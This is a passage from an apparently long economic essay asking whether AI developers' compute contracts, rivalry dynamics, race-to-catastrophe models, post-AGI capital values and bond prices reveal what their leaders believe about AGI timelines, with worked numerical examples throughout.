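OpenAI's shortfall was as large, in percentage terms, as the one Amodei said would be ruinous in his example. OpenAI could absorb it because it had about $130 billion on its balance sheet and expected to use up $45 billion in 2026. It will be less able to absorb such a shortfall if it carries out its plans. In July it projected spending $856 billion by 2030, an average of $171 billion a year. If revenue stayed at $50 billion, $130 billion of cash would cover the gap for about 13 months at that rate, even with no other costs. OpenAI could cut its projected spending, and probably would, but the projection as it stands fails the kind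 of test that Anthropic's contracts pass.

### Altman's case for buying more

In a post of 6 November 2025 quoted by PC Gamer, Altman wrote that having too little computing power was a more serious and more likely risk for OpenAI than having too much. According to CIOL, he pointed out that large projects take years to build and that OpenAI already had to limit how much its customers could use. Six weeks earlier, Quartz reports, he had acknowledged that people would lose money by overinvesting as well as by underinvesting.

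The newsvendor rule supports Altman's view that a shortage is worse than a surplus. If r is 3, a missing unit of compute costs twice as much as an unsold one. But a company following the rule would keep ordering until a shortage was less likely than a surplus. If Altman was right that a shortage was both worse and more likely, OpenAI had ordered too little, perhaps because it couldn't get more chips or more money.

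Altman's argument doesn't compare the consequences of buying too little compute with those of buying too much. A developer that buys too little loses sales and some research but can order more the next year, unless rivals have taken the supply, while one that buys far too much may go bankrupt within a year. In September 2025, the consulting firm Bain estimated that AI companies would need about $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing power needed to meet demand, and would fall $800 billion short. That forecast predates most of Anthropic's growth, but a shortfall of that size would bankrupt some of the companies that had followed Altman's reasoning when buying compute.

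### Whether industry growth answers Patel

Patel accepted that being wrong by a year could be dangerous, but replied that Amodei's own range ended in 2029, so even on the slowest version of that timeline Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by then. Amodei had already said that nobody could produce that much by mid-2027. For 2029, Amodei relied on his estimate that the industry was tripling its compute each year.

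$10 trillion spread over five years, as in Amodei's example, is $2 trillion a year. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 133 to 200 gigawatts a year. Amodei expected the whole industry to build 30 to 40 gigawatts in 2027 and about 300 in 2029. Patel's figure was therefore impossible for 2027 and would be roughly half of the industry's total in 2029.

Anthropic alone is unlikely to come close. According to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and would have 3 to 4 by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. These numbers may be low, because OpenAI had an incentive to make its rival look small. They imply that Anthropic's capacity would grow about 2.3 times a year, and at that rate it would reach about 40 gigawatts by the end of 2029.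 If its capacity instead tripled each year after 2027, it would reach about 68. These totals are between a fifth and a half of what Patel thought Anthropic should want.

OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025. At that pace it would reach about 154 gigawatts by the end of 2029, which is the scale Patel had in mind. But at Amodei's prices, that growth would use up the $856 billion OpenAI planned to spend by 2030 sometime during 2029. So even OpenAI, whose chief executive worries more about having too little compute, hasn't planned to buy as much as Patel's argument requires.

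Amodei can therefore cite threefold growth to answer Patel about the industry, but not about Anthropic. The lead time for compute gives him a better answer. If compute takes one to two years to arrive, Anthropic can wait until late 2027 or 2028 to order most of what it needs for the end of 2029, so those orders were not yet due when Patel challenged him in February 2026.

Anthropic's later purchases fit this explanation. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic's fixed purchase commitments grew almost fivefold in the first half of 2026, from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion. Its run-rate revenue grew about as fast over roughly the same period. A company waiting for evidence of demand would behave this way, but so would a company that had no opinion about AGI and ordered in proportion to its sales. The purchases therefore hardly help to distinguish the two.

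### What hedging implies about belief

A company's refusal to buy compute can reflect different beliefs depending on its decision rule. Suppose it turns down a block of compute that would earn three times its cost if large revenue arrived by 2029, and nothing otherwise. If the company cares only about expected profit, it must think the chance of that revenue is no more than 33%. But if it also has a tenth-percentile solvency limit and couldn't pay for the block without the revenue, it would refuse unless it thought the chance was at least 90%.

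Amodei can therefore think a "country of geniuses" by early 2029 is as likely as not and still decline to buy the compute. Critics who infer from Anthropic's restraint that he privately expects AGI in ten years overlook the risk that the company could go bankrupt if it bought the compute and AGI arrived later than expected.

The same reasoning limits what AI leaders can claim. Under the tenth-percentile rule, a leader who was 95% sure of large revenue by 2029 would have no reason to hold back on compute for that year. A leader who hedges is giving later dates a good deal of probability. If that leader tells the public that AGI will arrive by 2029, without giving a probability, the statement is more confident than the belief the company acts on. Amodei's "50/50" fits Anthropic's purchases much better than "AGI by 2029".

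The uncertainty may be mostly about revenue, since a company can be confident about what its models will soon do and much less sure who will pay for it. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. Kahn notes that Anthropic also told them in the prospectus to expect slower revenue growth over time.

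A company could justify almost any purchase as a hedge unless it commits to surviving a particular bad case. On the slow path described above, Anthropic could take on about $55 billion more in payments before 2031. If it agrees to pay much more than that without faster growth, new capital or a way to cancel, fear of bankruptcy will no longer explain its purchases.

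## Rivals and the pressure to spend whatever one believes

A developer might spend past its solvency limit if holding back looked just as dangerous, because a rival with more compute could train a better model and take its customers. On this view, companies build because their competitors do, whatever they believe about AGI. A small game with invented payoffs shows when this is true.

### A game in which belief makes no difference

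Two companies each decide whether to build data centres or hold.

| | Business stays ordinary | AGI comes soon |
|---|---|---|
| Both build | 2 each | 20 each |
| One builds, the other holds | 8 for the builder, −5 for the holder | 50 for the builder, −40 for the holder |
| Both hold | 5 each | 10 each |

Suppose the rival builds. Building then beats holding by 7 if business stays ordinary (2 against −5) and by 60 if AGI comes soon (20 against −40). If p is the company's probability that AGI comes soon, its average gain from building is

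7 × (1 − p) + 60 × p = 7 + 53p

If the rival holds, the two gains are 3 and 40, and the average is 3 + 37p. Both averages are positive at every p from 0 to 1, so the company builds whatever it believes and whatever it expects the rival to do. It builds with probability 1 whether it is certain that AGI is near or certain that it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the spending is no evidence of what the company believes.

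Two companies that doubt AGI, putting p below 3/13 (about 23%), would both do better if both held. Each would get 5 + 5p on average, against 2 + 18p if both built. But neither can safely hold on its own, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Above 23%, both do better if both build. The companies build in either case, so an outsider can't tell from their data centres whether they believe in AGI or built only because of their rival.

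Microsoft seems to be a real example of a company that spends heavily even though its chief executive, Satya Nadella, is sceptical of AGI claims. To justify this, Nadella needed only to think that cloud customers would go elsewhere if Microsoft ran short of capacity.

### When belief matters again

In this game, building is safe even if AGI doesn't come, since two builders still earn 2 each. That is generous. Suppose instead that ordinary business leaves each builder with idle data centres and a loss of w to write off. If the rival builds, the company's average gain from building becomes

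(7 − w) × (1 − p) + 60 × p

and the company should now build only if p is above (w − 7) / (w + 53). If the rival holds, the threshold is (w − 3) / (w + 37).

| Write-off if business stays ordinary | Lowest p at which to build if the rival builds | Lowest p at which to build if the rival holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Any |
| 5 | Any | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 15% |
| 20 | 18% | 30% |
| 40 | 35% | 48% |

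With a write-off of 20, a company will build alongside its rival only if it puts the chance of AGI soon above 18%. Suppose believers put it at 50%, half of the non-believers at 20% and the other half at 5%. All the believers build, but only half the non-believers do. Believers are therefore twice as likely to build, so someone who started at even odds that a company was a believer should be 67% confident after seeing it build.

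A company that puts the chance at 25% would build if it expected its rival to build and hold if it expected its rival to hold. Its decision then depends on its guess about the rival, so an outsider who sees it build learns about that guess as well as its timeline.

An idle data centre would hurt Anthropic far more than Microsoft, which has other profits to cover the loss. A large purchase by Anthropic is therefore better evidence of belief in AGI than an equally large one by Microsoft.

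Real companies also choose how much to build, which the game leaves out. Rivalry may force a company to match its competitors, but not to exceed them. Without a write-off, the gain from building when a rival also builds is 7 for a company that rules out AGI and 33.5 for one that gives it even odds, so the second company has reason to keep buying after the first has stopped. Capacity beyond what a company needs to keep up is therefore better evidence of its beliefs about AGI than total capacity, though it is hard to measure when every company is trying to keep up with the others.

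### How preemption uses up the gain from waiting

The game takes place at one moment, but companies also choose when to build. A company alone in its market might wait for cheaper chips and better information. Preemption, or investing early to stop a rival from taking the prize first, can eliminate most of the gain from waiting.

Suppose the first company to open a data centre of some new type earns a profit that depends on the date, and the second always earns 5:

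| First company opens | Profit to the first company |
|---|---|
| Now | −20 |
| In one year | 5 |
| In two years | 25 |
| In three years | 40 |
| In four years | 35 |

A company with no rival would open in three years and earn 40. If a rival plans to open then, the company does better to open in two years and earn 25 than to open second and earn 5. The rival can reason the same way, so it will want to open even earlier. This stops at one year, when opening first also earns only 5. Competition has moved the opening forward by two years and reduced what the first company earns from 40 to 5.

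The economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole worked out this logic in 1985 for two companies deciding when to adopt a new technology whose price is falling. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) summarizes this line of work as showing that competition makes companies enter earlier, until leading and following have the same payoff.

An early purchase can therefore mislead in both directions. Someone who saw the company open after one year might conclude that it expected the best market then, when it expected that in year three. If the best market means large AI revenue, the company's timeline would seem shorter than it is.

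Fear of a rival can also delay investment. In 2002 the economist Helen Weeds studied two companies that could each start research towards the same patent. Starting costs money that a company can't recover, success depends on luck, the patent's value rises and falls over time, and the winner takes everything. Depending on the values of these factors, either one company moves early to preempt the other, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's analysis, or each holds back because starting would provoke the other to start, and both would then pay for a race. When they hold back, they may wait even longer than if they were cooperating. Tan repeats Weeds's comparison of the companies to marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint.

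Weeds's result means that a company can believe the prize is very large and still hold back. But mutual delay lasts only if each company can respond quickly when the other moves. Data centres are slow to build, so a developer that waited for a rival to start would be well behind before its own capacity opened, unless it could rent some. The industry's behaviour in 2026 looks like preemption, since Amodei estimated that it was tripling its compute every year, which would be unlikely if companies were generally waiting.

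A company may also want its rivals to think it is far ahead, because a rival with no hope of catching up may stop trying. This possible motive is another reason to give announcements less weight than contracts, although discouraging Anthropic was at most a side benefit of OpenAI's memo to investors about its compute advantage.

### Why fear of disaster may not slow a race

Several AI leaders warn that AGI could be catastrophic, and critics also ask how they can mean it while spending money on the race to build it. Economists have recently published several models of this question, in which beliefs about danger often have surprisingly little effect on what the companies do.

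Tan considers two players, each able to deploy AGI first. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π, the AGI is safe and the first player wins nearly all of its value V. Otherwise, a catastrophe costs both players D. The payoffs, when the second player gets no share of the prize, are

first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. The player deploys first whenever V is above I / π, however large D is.

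Suppose deploying AGI first costs $100 billion, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion. Deploying first is better than coming second if AGI is worth more than $125 billion, but it makes money on average only if AGI is worth more than ($100 billion + $200 billion) / 0.8 = $375 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose money. If AGI is worth $200 billion, for example, the first player expects to lose $140 billion and the second $200 billion. Raising the cost of catastrophe to $10 trillion moves the upper end of the region to $2.6 trillion but leaves the lower end at $125 billion.

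A player who thinks the rival is careless has even more reason to hurry. If the rival's AGI has only a 70% chance of being safe, deploying first reduces the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth $100 billion to a player who would lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe. That covers the whole cost, so the player would go first even if AGI had no commercial value. Tan calls this gain the saviour premium and sees the same reasoning in statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk.

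All of this depends on the rival being certain to deploy, so that the second player suffers the catastrophe anyway. If the rival would wait too, the second player loses $140 billion by deploying and nothing by waiting, so deploying is a mistake. Tan defends the assumption by setting the model late in the race, when both players are already accelerating, but that setting makes the model a poor guide to data-centre orders in 2026. Deploying still isn't proof of hypocrisy, since someone in Tan's race could sincerely fear catastrophe and deploy anyway. But a player has to think that AGI will be worth more than $125 billion, or that a rival's AGI would be more dangerous, so deploying is evidence of some belief about AGI.

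### When rivals would stop together

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that respond to each other. They develop their technology at the same speed until each stops for good. Better technology raises a company's profits and lowers its rival's, but each advance by the leader risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Only developing new technology creates this risk, so it ends when both companies stop.

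Each company weighs how much another year of development would raise its profits against the chance of disaster that year. If the year would raise profits by 20% against a rival that stood still at the same level, the company would continue until the risk reached 20% a year. Against a rival that had never started, another year might add only 12%, and the company would stop when the risk reached 12%. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each company sees at once when the other stops, the leader will stop somewhere between these two points. Competition therefore makes the companies take more risk than a monopolist would, but within a limit.

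Past that limit, each company wants to stop if the other does. Hassabis and Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. But it is hard to know whether competitors have stopped. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, it can be rational for both companies to race for ever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each company thinks the other is likely enough to be a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust is moderate, faster news can even do harm, because each company may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first.

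Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself* describes an industry in which companies could be slow to learn what their rivals are doing. *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*, by 龙, quotes the essay as arguing that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who continued in secret while others paused might take the lead.

In a second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading company gets ahead of it. The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves by keeping level with safety research. If racing raises both companies' profits by 30% a year, and safety research moves at half of full speed, pacing gives up half of that growth. The two companies together then do better by racing unless the danger it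 adds is equivalent to at least a 15% yearly chance of disaster.

When the danger is low, only racing can last. At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing can, and when the danger is high, only pacing can. Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can keep new models hidden for longer, because a company that starts racing can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

In the intermediate range of danger, two companies with the same beliefs about profit and danger could be racing or pacing, so you can't infer those beliefs from their speed. You can infer more when the danger is high, because companies that kept racing even though each could see what the other was doing would probably not believe the danger was high. This reasoning only counts danger to the companies' own profits, though, so a company could accept a 10% yearly risk of disaster while knowing that the public would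 not.

### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect for three labs that divide their compute between customers, safety research and making their models more capable. If the labs race, they would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

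The labs have the same beliefs in both cases, so competition alone accounts for the nearly fourfold difference in speed. A worried lab can't do much on its own. If it halves the share of its compute that it uses for capability, its own arrival moves only from 18 months to 22.1, because its stock of compute keeps growing. Its rivals slow down in response, but only part of the way to the common rule.

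However, Gan inferred the strength of the rivalry rather than measuring it. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then calculated how strong the rivalry must be to make them do so. At that speed, each month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard (roughly, the sum of the monthly risks) by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience, plus the fact that each lab bears only part of the harm it causes, would lead a lab to give up a reduction of 0.75 points. Gan attributes the rest to rivalry because the model includes no other possible cause.

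Optimism would explain a lab's speed just as well as rivalry does. A lab that thought the chance of catastrophe at full speed was far below 75% would race even without much pressure from rivals. When Gan lowers that chance to 25%, rivalry accounts for 44% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65%. Both figures are averages over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. Critics of AI leaders usually assume a strength of rivalry and infer what the leaders believe from how fast they move. Gan instead starts from what they believe and infers how strong the rivalry is, and speed alone can't show which of them is right.

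None of these models includes a company that doubts AGI will come. They explain why a company that expects AGI might race, which bears only on the numerator of the likelihood ratio. The denominator depends on what sceptics do, and the spending of companies like Microsoft is better evidence of that than any of the models.

### What companies say about their rivals

Anthropic makes the strongest claim about competitive pressure. According to Mowshowitz, the company says in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it does not "close the loop" of AI that improves AI. He infers from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone. If Gan is right that one lab's restraint achieves little, refusing to slow down alone is defensible even for a company that wants everyone to slow down.

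A company that thought self-improving AI was decades away would be unlikely to tell investors that its business depended on it. The claim is some evidence that the company believes it is closer, though companies list every serious risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic was vaguer about timing in June. The timeline in its essay dates closing the loop to "20XX?", and the essay describes full self-improvement as "not inevitable".

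Some of the pressure comes from Anthropic's own contracts. Kahn quotes the prospectus: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for the compute commitments. Anthropic therefore has to win customers that OpenAI and Google also need to fill their data centres. Rivalry may have led Anthropic to sign the contracts, but it chose how many to sign, and they now make the rivalry fiercer.

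Like Altman, executives at richer companies describe building too little as the greater danger. Ruth Porat, president of Google's parent company Alphabet, said of long-term investment, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). Her argument is about lead times and would hold for any product with fast-growing demand.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate but "the risk is higher on the other side", according to Fortune (2025). He gave the example of a company that built too slowly when superintelligence was possible in three years. Meta had recently committed at least $600 billion to American data centres and other domestic spending through 2028.

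"Possible" is a low bar. Suppose that overbuilding would cost Meta $200 billion if superintelligence did not come, and that underbuilding would cost it $2 trillion if it did. Meta should build if

p × $2 trillion > (1 − p) × $200 billion

which holds whenever p is above 9%. Someone who thought there was a 90% chance that superintelligence was more than three years away would still build. Zuckerberg's spending therefore fits his words, but it would be wrong to cite it as a sign that he expects superintelligence by 2028.

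The same goes for anyone who treats the industry's spending as proof that AGI is near. A leader who tells critics that rivals forced the company to spend can't also cite the size of its data centres as a measure of conviction.

### Scale, products and contract length

Rivalry explains well why companies with very different views about AGI all build a great deal, and why they build sooner than each would alone. It explains the differences in their spending less well, because both companies build in the simple game, while Anthropic has held back for fear of bankruptcy.

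A company can reasonably fear both rivals and bankruptcy, since the first fear sets a minimum on what it buys and the second sets a maximum. But its leader can't justify every decision by citing whichever fear fits. If keeping up with rivals costs more than the company could pay in the bad case it has chosen to plan for, it has to give up either keeping up or being able to survive that case. If it chooses to keep up, it is betting its survival on early revenue, like the builder who faces a large write-off in the game, and its spending becomes fairly strong evidence of what it expects.

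The race models explain product choices less well. A developer in a close race for AGI would want its chips for research, and the models include no reason for it to sell advertising or design a device. Competition with Google and Meta for users may explain why OpenAI is doing both, but a company with no view about AGI would compete for users in the same way.

The reply is weakest on contract length. Rivals pressure a company to have a certain amount of capacity by a certain date. A five-year contract and a twenty-year contract for the same power plant provide the same capacity on that date, so rivalry gives no direct reason to prefer the longer one. The choice depends on how much more the shorter one costs.

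The $10 billion power plant described earlier costs its tenant about $1.0 billion a year for twenty years, or $2.5 billion a year for five if no other tenant would ever want it. If the owner expects later tenants to pay 60% of the twenty-year rate for the remaining fifteen years, it needs only $1.6 billion a year for the first five. For a tenant that also pays $8 billion a year in chip rent, the extra $0.6 billion raises the total bill by about 7%. Anthropic paid between 16% and 50% extra for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, so 7% would be bearable.

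Anthropic has shorter contracts for some capacity, such as its SpaceX agreements, and InterCapital describes an arrangement with Google and Broadcom that supplies chips from 2027 to 2031. Neither involved building a gas plant for a single customer. In a shortage, rivalry can lengthen contracts indirectly, because the owner of a planned plant can refuse a five-year contract and sign with the next developer in line. But if Anthropic turned down a shorter contract at a price like the one above, rivalry doesn't explain why it signed the longer one.

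A company that expected AGI to make the plant worthless would have readily accepted such an offer. Leaving after five years would save it $3.6 billion in present value, and the owner, who expects business as usual, would be content to find another tenant. A company that expected AGI to make power scarcer and more valuable would want the full twenty years at today's price. A company's choice would then depend more on what it thinks a power plant will be worth after AGI than on its rivals, or even on when it expects AGI.

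## Whether capital keeps its value after AGI

A power contract that runs into the 2040s is a good purchase for someone who expects AGI by 2029 if the power will be worth more once AGI exists. Some people expect capital in general to gain value in the same way. They argue that once machines can do people's work, the owners of machines will collect most of the income, so anyone who expects AGI should want long-lived assets.

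### How owners could end up with most of the income

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) argues against the common remark that money won't matter after AGI. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy today, because talented people are rare, hard for outsiders to judge, and often more attached to their own projects than to pay. After AGI, anyone who could afford the chips could run a copy of the best AI researcher. Money would then buy expert work directly, and people with only their labour to sell would lose most of their bargaining power.

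How much the owners gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily capital can stand in for labour. In a standard production function,

Y = [0.4 × K^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.6 × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The 0.4 is capital's weight, which equals its share of income when K and L are both 1. If σ is 2, the inner exponents are one half. Raising capital per worker a hundredfold multiplies the capital term by √100 = 10, so capital's share becomes

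(0.4 × 10) / (0.4 × 10 + 0.6) = 87%

If σ is 0.5, the exponents are −1. The capital term shrinks to a hundredth of its size, and the share falls below 1%.

| Elasticity | Capital's share of income after a hundredfold rise in capital | Income per unit of capital, compared with before | Wages, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.03% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 40% | 6% | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 87% | 46% | 4.6 times |

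Each unit of capital earns less than before in every row. With an elasticity of 2, owners as a group do well because they own a hundred times as much capital, but a company that kept one data centre throughout would lose more than half its income. The function holds technology fixed, and better technology could offset some of this loss. Still, the argument applies more to people who keep reinvesting than to the owner of any particular building from 2026.

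In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Patel and the economist Philip Trammell say they think the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has been below 1 until now. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. They add that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. They expect advanced AI and robots to push the elasticity above 1, though they don't say when, and capital's share of income would then tend towards 100%.

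People may keep wanting things that only people can provide. If machines made everything else cheap, spending could shift towards nurses or actors, and labour's share of income could rise. Trammell and Patel's scenario therefore requires buyers to accept machine-made alternatives as reasonably close substitutes. Trammell addresses this objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, noting that in every standard model of automation, labour's share falls towards zero if automation goes far enough.

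AGI in the ordinary sense may not be enough for capital to replace labour, because it covers only intellectual work. People would still do wiring, plumbing and construction until robots improve, and until then the owner of a half-built data centre might have to pay electricians more than ever.

### Land, power, chips and software

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) complains of losing track of the separate questions in Trammell and Patel's essay, including how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Both questions matter to an AI developer because it owns particular assets rather than a share of all the world's capital. How well an asset keeps its value depends heavily on whether AGI could cheaply make more of it, because nobody will pay more for an old one than for an equally good replacement.

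Land isn't necessarily a great investment just because AGI can't make more of it. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for about 5% of world income, with few signs that this share is rising. They also point out that the price of a median American house, $411,000, would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building or the neighbours, and neither helps anyone run AI. A data-centre site does help if it comes with a power supply.

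Electricity is useful to every AI system, whoever trained it. A commenter on L Rudolf L's essay argues that a nuclear plant that powers AI should therefore hold its value much better than cash. Grid connections are scarce because permits and construction take years. While that remains true, a developer with twenty years of power at a 2026 price has something its rivals will want. The advantage shrinks if AGI makes construction much faster, and Trammell and Patel think automated factories could eventually go almost anywhere, including international waters and space. Permits and construction will probably change more slowly than software, so power looks like the safest of a developer's assets for at least the first few years after AGI.

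Chips are a poor store of value. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year, compared with an old rule of thumb of 5% to 10% for capital in general. At that rate, a chip keeps 34% of its value after three years and 17% after five. AGI could make each chip's work more valuable, but it would also speed up the design of better chips. If AGI doubled what a given amount of computing earns, a three-year-old chip would earn 69% of what it earned when new, and a five-year-old chip would earn 34%. AGI therefore benefits chip owners mainly if it arrives soon after they buy the chips.

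Software is even more likely to lose its value, since AGI could rewrite most of it. Trained models may lose their value fastest. Patel told Amodei that a developer that stopped training new models would profit for about two months before losing its lead. Yet Trammell and Patel expect proprietary technology to make up a growing share of companies' value. That could happen if companies kept improving their technology and kept it secret, even though no single version would stay valuable for long.

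A brand may outlast its product, because a hospital's years of good experience with a supplier are hard to copy. But customers rely on brands partly because comparing suppliers is tedious, and AGI could do the comparing for them. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. OpenAI's planned device is a bet that people's habits will survive AGI, which is much less certain than their continued need for electricity.

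Anthropic rents nearly all its compute, but a renter with a fixed price also gains when market prices rise. If Anthropic paid $1 billion a year for power and AGI doubled the market price three years into the contract, it would save $1 billion a year for the remaining two years of a five-year contract, or the remaining seventeen of a twenty-year contract. These savings are a direct reason to prefer the longer contract, which rivalry did not provide. They are also consistent with combining long power contracts with five-year chip leases.

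The same reasoning makes the complaint about buying too little harder to answer. A developer that expects the price of power to double should want far more of it than Anthropic has signed for, and only the fear of bankruptcy explains why it doesn't buy more.

### When AI can build AI

Amodei expects three or four companies to dominate AI, as they do cloud computing. A newcomer would need something like $100 billion and rare skills, and its entry would reduce everyone's margins, including its own. He therefore expects profits that are neither huge nor zero. He also thinks AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, which should further protect margins.

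He then raised an objection to his own forecast. If AI models could build other AI models, that ability might spread through the economy. This would amount to "commoditizing the whole economy at once", and no company would have a lasting advantage in anything. He expected any such change to come well after the "country of geniuses". Patel thought AI research was especially exposed to commoditization because it depends heavily on raw intellect and because advances in AI algorithms already spread faster than almost any other technology.

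AGI would remove the need for rare skills but would still require chips and power. Profits might then move from the companies that design models to whoever controls the compute. Trammell and Patel cite a historical pattern in which most of the gains from a new technology went to the owners of things used alongside it. Railways, for example, benefited traders of goods more than owners of track.

A developer in that position would resemble a landlord with a large mortgage. The site described earlier costs $8 billion a year in chip rent and $1 billion in power. If competition pushed the price of AI services down to the market price of compute, the developer would make $1.8 billion a year when that price was 20% above its contracted costs and lose the same amount when it was 20% below.

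Anthropic told investors that its business depends on "closing the loop", the ability that its chief executive, Amodei, said might destroy every company's advantage. If Anthropic succeeds, its compute contracts could be worth more than its models, but it would have to keep paying for them during a period in which Amodei says he doesn't know what would happen.

### Why fast growth makes distant payments lighter

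Economists link growth to interest rates with a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + θg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, δ is impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less useful as people get richer. People who expect to be much richer in fifteen years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow now, so interest rates have to rise until enough of them are willing to lend.

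With δ at 1% and θ at 1, a payment of $100 due in fifteen years has these values today:

| Growth per year | Interest rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | $64 |
| 10% | 11% | $21 |
| 15% | 16% | $11 |
| 20% | 21% | $6 |
| 30% | 31% | $2 |

Amodei expects economic growth of 10% to 20% a year, though he worries that it could reach 50% around Silicon Valley and barely change elsewhere. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses 30% growth as its benchmark for AI that transforms the economy.

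For someone who expects 15% growth, fixed payments due far in the future have a low present value. Anthropic owes about $449 billion between 2031 and 2045. If those payments are spread evenly, their present value at the end of 2026 is $318 billion at a 3% discount rate and $92 billion at 16%. If growth sped up only in 2031, their present value would be $148 billion. Fast growth therefore reduces the present value of these later payments, which critics find strangest, much more than that of payments due before 2031, which are the most likely to bankrupt the company.

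These results are sensitive to θ. Chow and colleagues estimated it using growth forecasts from 89 countries and inflation-adjusted interest rates, and found an average of about 0.5. At that value, 15% growth implies an interest rate of 8.5%, and the $100 payment is worth $29 instead of $11.

Some of Anthropic's payments aren't fixed. If a payment starts at $100 and rises by 2.5% a year, the instalment due in fifteen years is worth $16 today at 16% interest, which is still a small burden. Fuel costs matter more, because if gas prices rose as fast as a fast-growing economy, a $100 fuel bill would grow by 15% a year, and the bill due in fifteen years would be worth $88 today. Anthropic's planned gas-powered sites combine fixed rent, which someone who expects explosive growth should welcome, with uncapped fuel costs, which should worry them.

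High interest rates also reduce the present value of distant revenue, so if a site earned the same amount each year, its profit in 2041 would be discounted as heavily as its rent. A long contract benefits from fast growth only if the site's earnings grow while its payments don't. That is plausible for scarce power, but much less so for chips, which have to be replaced every few years.

### What bond prices show

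In their original blog post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either AI would not transform the economy for decades or the markets were badly wrong. Someone who believed the markets were wrong should take out the longest loans available before lenders recognized the mistake.

The link between growth and interest rates might fail for three reasons. People who are unsure whether AI will enrich or ruin them may save more as a precaution. New products may keep extra money useful however rich people become. People who care mostly about having more than their neighbours gain nothing if everyone gets richer together. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing.

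The evidence since then has mostly gone against the simple version. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bonds around 30 dates on which leading developers released major models. Long-term interest rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters brought forward their date for AGI. In a simple model, that would mean investors had lowered their expectations of growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely. But it could also mean that investors expect the gains to go to wealthy people who save a lot. Federal Reserve officials have also been debating AI's effect on interest rates (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026).

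In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand from shares rises from 6% to over 20%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In that world, a $100 payment that a developer had to make in fifteen years would be worth nearly $100 today, while $100 of revenue received at that time and as risky as shares would be worth about $6. Borrowing would be cheap, but long contracts paid for out of uncertain revenue would look very unattractive.

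Technology companies borrowed for very long periods in 2026. In February, Google's parent Alphabet sold £1 billion of 100-year bonds at a little over 6% interest. Under the Ramsey rule, someone who expected 15% growth and 2% inflation would discount future payments at about 18%, so the payments on every £100 borrowed would be worth only £33 today. With 2% growth, they would be worth £120. By this measure, the loan pays off even if 15% growth doesn't start until about 2056.

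The sale therefore fits a belief in AGI by 2029, but it fits a belief in AGI in 2050 almost as well. It also makes sense without any belief in AGI, since pension funds and insurers want very long bonds, and Motorola sold a hundred-year bond in 1997. The sale was also small, since £1 billion is less than 1% of what Alphabet planned to invest that year.

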